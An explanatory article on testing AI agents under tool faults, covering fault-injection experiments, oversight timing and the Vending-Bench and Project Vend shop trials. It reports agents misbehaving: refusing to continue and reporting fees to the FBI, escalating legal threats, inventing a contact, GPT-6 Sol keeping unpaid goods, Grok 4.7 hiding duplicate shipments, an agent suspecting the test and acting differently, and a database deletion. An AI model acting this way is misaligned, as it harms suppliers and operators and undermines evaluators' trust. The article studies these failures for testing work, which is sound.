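# Testing AI agents when things go wrong: faults, rollback and fast unintended actions

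## What it means to test an agent when things go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through software tools or a physical body. A shop might use one for purchasing. The agent reads the stock list, picks a supplier, places an order, reads the reply and starts again. Such an agent can do damage in two different ways. The supplier's system may confirm an order that it never recorded, so the agent plans the week around goods that will not arrive. Or the supplier's system may work perfectly while the agent places valid orders faster than anyone at the shop can notice and stop it. Engineers test an agent by deliberately creating such conditions in a setting where they do little harm, then watching what the agent and its safeguards do.

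The agent reaches the supplier through tool calls, each consisting of a request to outside software and the reply. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open interface that connects a client inside the agent's software to servers offering tools such as "place order" or "read stock". *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) treats this exchange as a boundary. A tester who controls the boundary can give the agent any reply without changing the agent or the supplier's software.

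### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from an older field, dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because nobody reads the incorrect data.

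One system's failure can be another system's fault. Suppose a programming mistake in the supplier's software loses some orders. The mistake is the fault, the missing database entry is the error, and the reply "order confirmed" is the supplier's failure. For the agent, that reply is an external fault that puts a false entry in its list of incoming goods. If the shelves are empty on Friday, the agent has failed too, even though it had no internal fault.

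The outcome alone often does not show where a failure began. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call. The agent is at fault if the replies contained a usable error message, but the tool is at fault if the request was valid and the outside service had changed its interface. Li and colleagues sorted 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub and found them concentrated in execution, tools, interfaces and infrastructure. A further 397 records from the research literature involved planning and reasoning more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may report tool problems more readily, so the counts do not establish how common each kind of failure is, but they give some reason to test agents with faulty tools as well as hard problems.

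The runaway purchasing agent can overspend even when all its tools work. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification did not describe what its users needed. "Keep the shelves full", with no spending limit, is one such specification.

### Classes of fault

A reply can have a content fault or a timing fault. A content fault means the reply arrives but is false or unusable, such as a wrong price, text where the agent's software needs a number, or an error message in place of a result. A timing fault means the reply comes too late or never.

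An error message at least announces itself. A silent fault is a wrong reply that looks valid and raises no error, and it is harder to handle. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built one into a simulated airline task: the tool returned the status "success" for a change to a reservation, while the stored reservation stayed as it was. The agent can discover this only by reading the reservation again. (Usage varies here. For Avižienis and colleagues a "silent failure" is one in which the system sends nothing at all, which is a matter of timing.)

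Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause. A transient fault is brief and clears up without intervention. An intermittent fault comes and goes, typically in bursts. The purchasing agent could meet any of these:

| | Wrong content | Wrong timing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | After an update, the price field always holds the price of one bottle instead of one case | The supplier has retired the old server, and no call ever returns |
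| Transient | A single reply carries the status of another customer's order | One confirmation arrives after the agent has stopped waiting |
| Intermittent | One of the supplier's two servers has an old price list, so prices flip back and forth | Replies stall whenever the supplier's system is busy |

The right response to a fault depends on whether it is transient, permanent or intermittent. Retrying usually gets past a transient fault but doesn't help with a permanent one. When a fault is intermittent, one successful reply is only weak evidence that it is gone. An agent that has encountered only one of these patterns may therefore have learned, or been given instructions for, a response that is wrong for the others.

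Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of a controlled fault in order to observe how a system responds; for agents this often means software that sits between agent and tool and alters, delays or withholds replies. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state, as when an engineer restores last night's copy of the stock database. Compensation is a new action that offsets one that nobody can erase, such as a refund. (In Avižienis and colleagues the same word means something else, the use of redundancy to mask an error.)

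Bounded autonomy means that something outside the model enforces limits on what the agent may do without approval, how much of it and how fast. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, requires every such limit to be enforced by a mechanism that does not depend on the model's output. For example, a payment account that refuses any order after the tenth would qualify, but an instruction in the prompt to spend carefully would not.

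### Scores from tasks where every tool works

Most well-known agent benchmarks do not include faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares existing tests and lists no fault injection for AgentBench, SWE-bench (software repair) or τ-bench (customer service), and only partial coverage for StableToolBench. That comparison comes from a benchmark built to fill the gap, but Iannillo and colleagues also complain that current tests assume tools respond correctly and on time.

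The omission matters because two agents can get the same score as long as every tool works. Suppose one purchasing agent checks each order against the supplier's records before it moves on, and another trusts the confirmation. Both finish every task when the confirmations are accurate, though the careful one takes longer, so their scores differ only when a confirmation is false.

An agent's average success rate can hide how badly it handles faults, even when the test includes a realistic share of them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks when tools work, and one task in twenty meets a fault. If faults do the agent no harm, its overall success rate is 95%. If it fails every task with a fault, the rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A buyer comparing 90% with 95% would hardly guess that one of the agents fails every task with a fault. Faults can lower performance steeply in practice. When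 Iannillo and colleagues injected them, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Srivastava offers a way to see what else is missing. For one kind of failure and one unit of use, such as a single order,

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm.

An ordinary benchmark helps estimate P(failure), but only for the conditions it contains. To estimate P(harm, given the failure), a tester must let the failure happen and see whether the safeguards catch it. Estimating severity requires evidence about money, goods and people. The formula is true by definition and can't be used to forecast harm until somebody measures each term, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the framework in practice. The formula also covers only harm that begins with a failure, so harm from intended behaviour or misuse needs a separate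 account.

Fault injection can make an agent seem to have ignored evidence that it had not yet seen. In the airline example, one agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before it reads the reservation, which is unchanged. Another makes the same false claim after reading the reservation. Both runs show that the fault spread, but only the second shows an agent disregarding evidence it already had. He and colleagues argue that before testers conclude that an agent disregarded contrary evidence, they should record when that evidence appeared.

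### The time needed to intervene

Human supervision protects the shop only if it is fast enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

The sum on the left is the intervention time. Noticing may depend on an alert and on somebody looking at a phone. Deciding includes working out whether forty orders for olive oil are the result of a malfunction or a promotion. Stopping takes time because requests already sent may still go through after someone presses the stop button. The right-hand side is the moment after which neither rollback nor compensation can restore what the shop had.

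Suppose a shop's agent starts placing one 200-euro order every 2 seconds. The staff need 120 seconds to notice, 50 to decide and 20 to make the stop take effect, 190 in all. In that time the agent places 95 orders, an exposure of 19,000 euros. If the payment system accepts no more than 10 orders an hour, the agent reaches the cap after 20 seconds and the exposure stays at 2,000 euros. Without the cap, the staff would have to notice, decide and stop the agent within 20 seconds to get the same result. In Srivastava's formula, the cap reduces the severity but does not change P(failure).

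Exposure is the most the shop can lose, and the actual loss depends on which orders it can still cancel. If the supplier accepts cancellations for an hour, staff who react after 190 seconds can cancel every order. If the supplier dispatches each order after 60 seconds, the 65 orders from the first 130 seconds have already left the warehouse when the stop takes effect, and the shop can no longer cancel those 13,000 euros of purchases.

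A cap on the number of orders does not limit the size of a single order. It also resets every hour, so an agent that goes wrong in the evening can place 80 orders worth 16,000 euros in eight unattended hours, nearly as much as with no cap but alert staff. This is presumably why Srivastava asks for bounds on the magnitude, rate, scope and duration of a failure together. The cap will also block the eleventh order in an hour on a day when the shop needs it.

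An agent can cause harm with a single action. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. A supervisor who takes 190 seconds to intervene cannot interrupt a deletion that fast. The control has to be in place before the action, either by requiring approval or by withholding the permission.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the agent comes through 300 trials without a failure. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

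(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use this "rule of three" for any *n* above 30, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

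For the purchasing agent, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. An agent that places 1,000 orders a day with a 1% failure rate would get about ten wrong daily. The exact formula requires 29 trials without a failure to put the upper bound on the failure rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%, so lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials.

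The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes this for age groups and sexes, and it holds for classes of fault too. If a tester spreads 300 trials evenly over the six cells of the table above, each cell gets 50 trials, and the bound for each cell is about 6%. If all 300 trials ran with working tools, they set no bound on failures under faults.

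All of this assumes that trials are independent, but trials of agents rarely are. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of fault detection, reused the same 24 tasks across models, faults and random seeds, so it bases its statistical conclusions on estimates that group trials by task. In the extreme case, where every repetition of a task ends the same way, a thousand trials on 24 tasks provide only as much information as 24 independent trials. The bound is then about 12%, rather than the 0.3% calculated by treating all thousand trials as independent.

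*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes how repeated runs can share a prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of a task. This makes a perfect record more likely to occur by luck. If suppliers send order confirmations in twenty equally common formats, and the agent always misreads one of them and never the others, its true failure rate is 5%. The chance of seeing 300 successes in a row is about two in ten million if the tester draws a format at random for each trial, but 95% if the tester picks one format at random and uses it for all 300.

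Other sources of dependence are harder to remove by design. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists users, families of tasks, retrieved documents and the agent's memory for services built on language models. For autonomous vehicles, it lists adjacent miles, routes, weather and software versions. The old trials may also no longer count after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools, so Srivastava's framework ties each piece of evidence to one configuration and gives it an expiry date.

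Failures are still correlated once the agent is in use. Avižienis and colleagues describe common-mode failures, in which similar errors, often with a shared cause, make several components fail at once. If a hundred shops run the same purchasing agent and their wholesaler publishes a wrong price list, all hundred may place the wrong order on the same morning, even if the agent's average failure rate is low.

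## Agents that order from suppliers: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has given agents much the same job as the last section's hypothetical purchasing agent, first in a simulation and then in real shops. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. The agent orders drinks and snacks, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each task is easy on its own, but the benchmark tests whether an agent can keep doing them all without losing track of its business.

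### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers by searching the web and emails them. The companies are real, but the simulation looks up each one online and has GPT-4o write a plausible reply. To place an order, the agent must send product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods reach its storage a few days later, and the agent receives an email when they arrive.

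Goods in storage must be moved to the vending machine before they can sell. A sub-agent, a second model with its own tools, simulates this physical work. The main agent sends it written instructions and can ask afterwards what it did. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also wait until the next morning.

A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who did not know the task beforehand did it once, in five hours.

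### A delivery counted too early

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. It went wrong in these steps:

1. The agent ordered goods and received a confirmation with an expected arrival date.
2. It took the goods as delivered before they had arrived, and told the sub-agent to fill the machine.
3. The sub-agent reported errors, because the goods were not in storage.
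4. The agent treated the errors as a breakdown of the whole system and searched for a support team that did not exist. It also misread the rule for ending the run. It assumed that ten days without sales would end it, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees.
5. It wrote to an imaginary executive team and then declared the business closed.
6. The simulation went on charging 2 dollars a day. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. The run ended almost 700 messages later.

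Checking the inventory once between steps 3 and 4, a few hours after the error, would have corrected the mistake. The agent had a tool for this, and it could also have waited for the email announcing the delivery. Waiting would have cost 2 dollars a day in fees, and in one of its last messages the agent put its remaining funds at 476 dollars, enough for another 238 days. Engineers use the term reconciliation for checking the outside system to see whether an uncertain action took effect before acting on a guess.

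The agent created the false entry itself when it turned "expected on Tuesday" into "here on Tuesday morning". The supplier and the tools were not at fault, since the confirmation gave an expected date and the sub-agent's error message was accurate. A tester who only injects false replies could miss the problem, because true replies are enough to trigger it. Backlund and Petersson found that this weakness caused most of the failed runs they examined, across several models.

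The agent also needs to repeat the check. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked the inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money, although an empty inventory could equally have meant that the delivery was still on its way. It then sent the supplier legal threats every day. Its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second, and its demands over a $272.50 order grew to more than $30,000.

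One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover. The agent had declared the business dead and stayed idle for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that the email announcing its delivery had come after its failed attempt to restock. It tried restocking again, and sales began.

### Why the worst run matters

| Net worth in dollars | Mean | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,217.93 | 476.00 | 0 |
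| o3-mini | 906.86 | 369.05 | 0 |
| One person, one run | 844.05 | 844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594.02 | 439.20 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373.36 | 264.00 | 0 |

On average, Sonnet earned far more than the person did, but its net worth grew in only three of the five runs, and it sold nothing in at least one. A shop owner with one agent running one shop would get the result of a single run, which could be far below the average.

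The worst run was worse than its score of 476 dollars suggests. That figure equals the starting cash minus twelve daily fees, so an agent that stops trading altogether loses very little. The score also leaves out the emails to the FBI and the threats to suppliers, which might do more harm to a real business than the lost sales.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent fails. If two of the five fail to make money, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A breakdown that occurs in one run in five, on average, has a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs. The single human run is even weaker evidence of how badly a person might do, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge, though the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task.

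The results count against a full context window as the general explanation for why agents derailed. The context window is the stretch of recent text that a model can take into account. Here it held 30,000 tokens (word fragments), and the agent could keep notes for anything older. If a full window were the cause, sales should have stopped at about the time it filled. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku's stopped on day 8, 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. These figures are averages for nine models, so they can't rule out that memory contributed in particular runs.

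### Scores in 2026

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are out of date. The current version runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final money balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Suppliers can also go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed.

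Agents now earn many times their starting cash of 500 dollars. On the September 2026 leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,514.70 dollars. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol followed with 14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 11,182, Grok 4.7 with 10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9,235. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars, four times the top score. The agents' scores are still averages over five or six runs, and such averages would have hidden Sonnet's failed runs in 2025.

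A higher balance does not always mean better handling of faults. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. To hide a duplicate shipment, an agent must first notice it, as testers hope it will, but it then keeps the goods. Keeping them raises a score based on the bank balance, so a test of ordering should also record what the agent does after it finds a mistake.

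*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder simulation, which gives one agent 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. The simulation models customer demand on a vending company's sales records and charges 35 yuan for each visit to refill a machine. The paper also tests a conventional program with fixed rules, which sets stock targets from recent sales, subtracts what is in the warehouse or already on order, and refills the machines weekly.

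Only one of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat the fixed rules, with average final assets of about 309,000 yuan compared with 211,000 for the rules. The other four ended between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs finished with more than the starting cash, so none collapsed as Sonnet's short run had. But Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times, always in the same simulated world.

A milder form of the old delivery mistake still occurs. On day 170 of one run, the model Kimi K3 sent 49 restocking instructions while an order was still in transit, and the simulator rejected all of them for lack of stock. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but those were not the products it was trying to move. It then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which Sonnet had failed to do. AutoVend makes this easier by listing goods in transit and any delayed orders in its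 daily report.

Agents also repeated mistakes they had already corrected. GLM-5.3-Flash had four restocking instructions rejected on day 163, worked around the problem, and sent the same four impossible instructions on day 168. Another Kimi run ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not say how common they are.

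### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, followed the simulation with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout, and real customers paid with real money. The supply side was partly simulated. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

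The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and reordered goods when stock ran low, but it lost money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it made up. When metal cubes became popular with the staff, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

In one episode, as in the simulated breakdowns, a false record about supplies was followed by escalation where a check would have helped. On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it announced that it would deliver products in person, and when staff objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know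 what caused the episode, so the resemblance may be superficial.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and changed much of the setup around them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists the additions, several of which correspond to earlier errors. The inventory system now showed what the agent had paid for each item, a web browser let it check prices and delivery information, and payment links let it collect money from customers before ordering. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before promising either, which tended to make prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic.

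The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. This is a case of bounded autonomy, because the limit applied however confident the agent was. Project Vend therefore did not test what happens when an agent pays suppliers on its own.

The business improved. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had found that none of its agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention. Anthropic's chart shows steady weekly profits from October 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* points out. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. This is plausible, but their effect is hard to isolate because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months, the staff grew tired of haggling, and there was no second shop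 that kept the old set-up.

Adding a supervisor that ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper helped less. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It also shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member stepped in. A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews is open to the common-mode failures described in the previous section.

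### The shop and the café of 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. A lead agent directs sub-agents for tasks such as procurement and logistics (Fortune, 2026). According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the San Francisco agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 100,000 dollars and a three-year lease, and within two weeks it had placed large unnecessary orders. The orders included candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). The shop was still losing money in September (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

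The café's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses, as the Associated Press reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The café can use surplus gloves later or return them, but if the agent didn't order bread the day before, it can't fix the mistake by noon.

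In Landymore's article, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that agents probably repeat orders because the earlier ones have dropped out of the context window. Backlund and Petersson's 2025 finding concerns a different failure, the point at which sales stopped for good, so the two explanations need not conflict. If Hanna Petersson is right, a list of open orders kept outside the model, like the one in AutoVend's daily report, should prevent many of the repeats. It would not have prevented the tomato purchases, because tomatoes were the wrong product from the start.

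These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists pick out the strangest purchases and nobody has published how many orders the two agents got right. The reports also don't show how much the mistakes cost. By May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 and made about $5,700 in sales, but much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs.

### What a simulated supplier can and cannot test

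In a simulation, the tester knows exactly when the goods arrived, so Backlund and Petersson could show that the agent, not the supplier, was wrong about the delivery. They could also start five runs from the same position, which isn't possible in a real café. The simulator can put a trusted supplier out of business on any day, and if the agent sends a false report to the FBI, nobody receives it.

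A simulated supplier fails only in the ways its designers thought of. Its replies come from a model told to sound realistic, with no real warehouse where stock gets miscounted and no bookkeeper who enters a payment under the wrong customer. Anthropic gives this limitation as part of its reason for running a real shop, which exposed its staff to situations they had not foreseen. A simulation also can't show whether a real wholesaler would take back goods ordered by mistake or stop answering the agent. According to Happy Mag's *Stockholm let an AI run a café*, the café's agent sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to reverse wrong orders.

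A newer difficulty is that agents recognise the test. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 (*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, 2026). The agent recalled from the published paper how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier went out of business, the agent thought this was staged, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Its response to a simulated bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a real one, and the error could run in either direction. An agent might be more careful under observation, or it might dismiss a real warning as part of a game.

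The original Vending-Bench also can't show how much a late delivery costs. Backlund and Petersson varied the starting cash, the daily fee and the memory size, but they did not repeat the same days with the delivery on time. To measure the effect of one fault, a tester has to change a single reply and keep everything else the same.

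## Tools that fail or return wrong data: fault-injection experiments

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that alters tool replies, and ran 1,350 trials with and without faults. The faults did a lot of damage, but the measured damage depends heavily on which faults the tester picks, how long they last, and how the scoring treats an agent that rightly gives up.

### How MCP-Injector works

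MCP-Injector behaves like a tool server towards the agent and like a client towards the real server. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a supplier for the price of olive oil. The call passes through four stages:

1. Observe: MCP-Injector reads the name of the tool and the arguments of the call.
2. Decide: it picks a fault or lets the call through. The choice depends on a list of faults with their probabilities, on any fault already in progress, and on a random number generator with a fixed seed, so the same sequence of calls meets the same faults again.
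3. Act: it forwards the call and alters the reply, or it delays the reply, withholds it or sends an error message instead.
4. Record: it logs what it did.

Six operators produce the faults:

| Operator | What MCP-Injector does | What the purchasing agent might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 43 euros a case instead of 48 |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 912 euros a case |
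| Invalid output | Converts the reply to a type the tool should never return | A bare number instead of a product record |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Access denied" |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | The right price, late |
| Silent drop | Never replies | Nothing |

The 30-second delay is half the connection's time limit. A delay beyond that limit would have the same effect as a silent drop. Iannillo and colleagues also used a seventh setting, which passes every reply through unchanged, to check whether the proxy itself affected scores. Scores with and without the proxy did not differ significantly.

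### A fault mix from bug reports

To decide how often each fault should occur, Iannillo and colleagues collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers. They removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, which left 57,240. GPT-4o sorted these by type of failure and how long the problem lasted. About three quarters described no failure and others were too vague to classify, so the fault frequencies are based on the remaining 13,824 threads.

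Of the faults in the mix, 71% are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are late or missing replies. By duration, 91% are permanent, 8% are intermittent, and less than 1% are transient.

These shares are based on the faults people report, and developers seldom open an issue about a timeout that clears up a second later. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress profile and make no claim that it matches the failure rates of working systems. Permanent faults made up an even larger share in the experiment because they repeat on every call, while the others soon stop. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, far too few to show how agents deal with them.

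### What the faults did

The experiment ran 25 tasks with every combination of two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions (no proxy, proxy without faults, proxy with faults) and three random seeds. The models were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. A framework is the software that runs the agent's loop and passes tool replies to the model. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored each finished run five times from 0 to 10, and the median was used as the run's score.

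Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23. Depending on the model and framework, the completion rate was 95% to 100% without faults and 88% to 97% with them, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have seen a small drop. Even among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

Part of this fall was unavoidable. Once MCP-Injector draws a permanent fault, it applies it to every later call to any tool. Permanent explicit errors make up 66% of the mix and permanent silent drops another 7%, so in nearly three quarters of draws the agent never gets a usable reply. No agent can look up live data under those conditions. A game-statistics task lost 97% of its score, while a unit-conversion task, which a model can do without tools, lost 19%.

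The scoring also treated some sensible behaviour as failure. One agent told the user that it could not reach the map search and offered to try another way, and it received 0 on every measure. In another run, the agent did the unit conversions from memory without ever calling the tool, and it got 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Agents answered from memory in this way in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and in 21 of the 450 runs through the proxy without faults, so this is mostly a habit of the agents that faults make more visible. The score of 3.23 is a reasonable measure of what users get when all the tools break, but a poor measure of how well the agent handled the breakage.

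The transcripts are better evidence of how agents handle faults. In Iannillo and colleagues' published case studies, agents treated permanent failures as temporary and kept retrying with small changes. One agent received "access denied" from all three of its tools, reasoned that it could stop, and then kept trying until it ran out of turns.

### Succeeding every time

*ReliabilityBench* uses milder faults and a stricter definition of success. It describes an agent by a function R(*k*, ε, λ), the chance that the agent completes a task in all *k* runs, averaged over tasks. Here ε measures how strongly the tester has reworded the instructions, for instance with synonyms or irrelevant details, and λ is how often tool calls fail.

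With ε and λ at zero, the function reduces to pass^*k*, a measure that ReliabilityBench takes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an 81% chance (0.9²) of succeeding twice in a row and a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. A shop that uses the agent for one order a day can expect at least one bad order in most eight-day periods.

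The average success rate doesn't determine pass^*k*, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose two agents are each tested on ten tasks. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row averaged over the tasks, is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. A tester has to repeat each task to tell them apart. The difference matters because the owner of the second agent can stop giving it the tenth task.

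The chance of a fault grows with the number of tool calls in a task. At the medium setting of ReliabilityBench, 17.5% of tool calls fail, so a task with five calls has a 62% chance (1 − 0.825⁵) of at least one fault.

Agents in ReliabilityBench nevertheless lost much less than those in the MCP-Injector experiment. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls lost 7.5 percentage points, and one that also reviews its own mistakes lost 10. Most of the faults cleared after a retry, and the simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 it met. How long the faults lasted is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference between the experiments, but the tasks, models and scoring also differed, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

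ReliabilityBench measured only a small part of its surface. It used two runs per task and one level of faults, and it tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both long out of date. Its claim that rate limits do more harm than timeouts is based on a difference of four runs, with 75 of 80 succeeding under rate limits and 79 of 80 under timeouts.

### Wrong replies that look right

Neither experiment cleanly compares faults that are reported to the agent with those that are not. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built for this comparison. It has 400 tasks in which an agent must chain several tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Only some tasks offer substitute tools. ToolMaze fixes the false reply and its position in the chain in advance, so every model meets the same fault.

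Zhu and colleagues measured a recovery rate, the share of runs that met the fault and then responded appropriately. Retrying counts if the fault is transient, switching to another tool counts if there is one, and stopping counts if the task has become impossible. An agent can therefore get full credit for honestly saying it can't do the task, unlike in the MCP-Injector experiment.

Average recovery rates for nine models, all of which had a warning in the prompt that tools might fail, were as follows. (The figures for wrong data follow from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.)

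| | Error message | Plausible but wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81% | 28% |
| Every call to that tool | 38% | 18% |

When a tool returned wrong data only once, agents could have recovered by calling it again, but they recovered in little more than a quarter of runs. A false reply with no error code gave them no reason to retry. The gap between silent and visible faults is smaller when the faults are permanent, mainly because agents handled even visible permanent faults badly.

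Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, but only 6% when one reply contained plausible but wrong data. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 7%. With the warning, they completed 28% and 43% of the tasks with wrong data. So these models can spot some bad data, and a good part of the failure comes from not looking for it. However, Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks with faults, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would distrust a correct reply. Too much distrust would also be a problem, for example in a purchasing agent that questions every price.

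*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same weakness with a more controlled method. Its software records a run in which all tools work, then replays it with exactly one reply changed. The agent sees the same data as before up to that reply, and live calls resume only once it departs from the recorded run. A developer can then add a safeguard and rerun the agent against the identical fault.

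Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, and each agent passed between 77 and 105 of them. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, error messages, refused permissions or changed data formats, but just under half of those with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with the year. Three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

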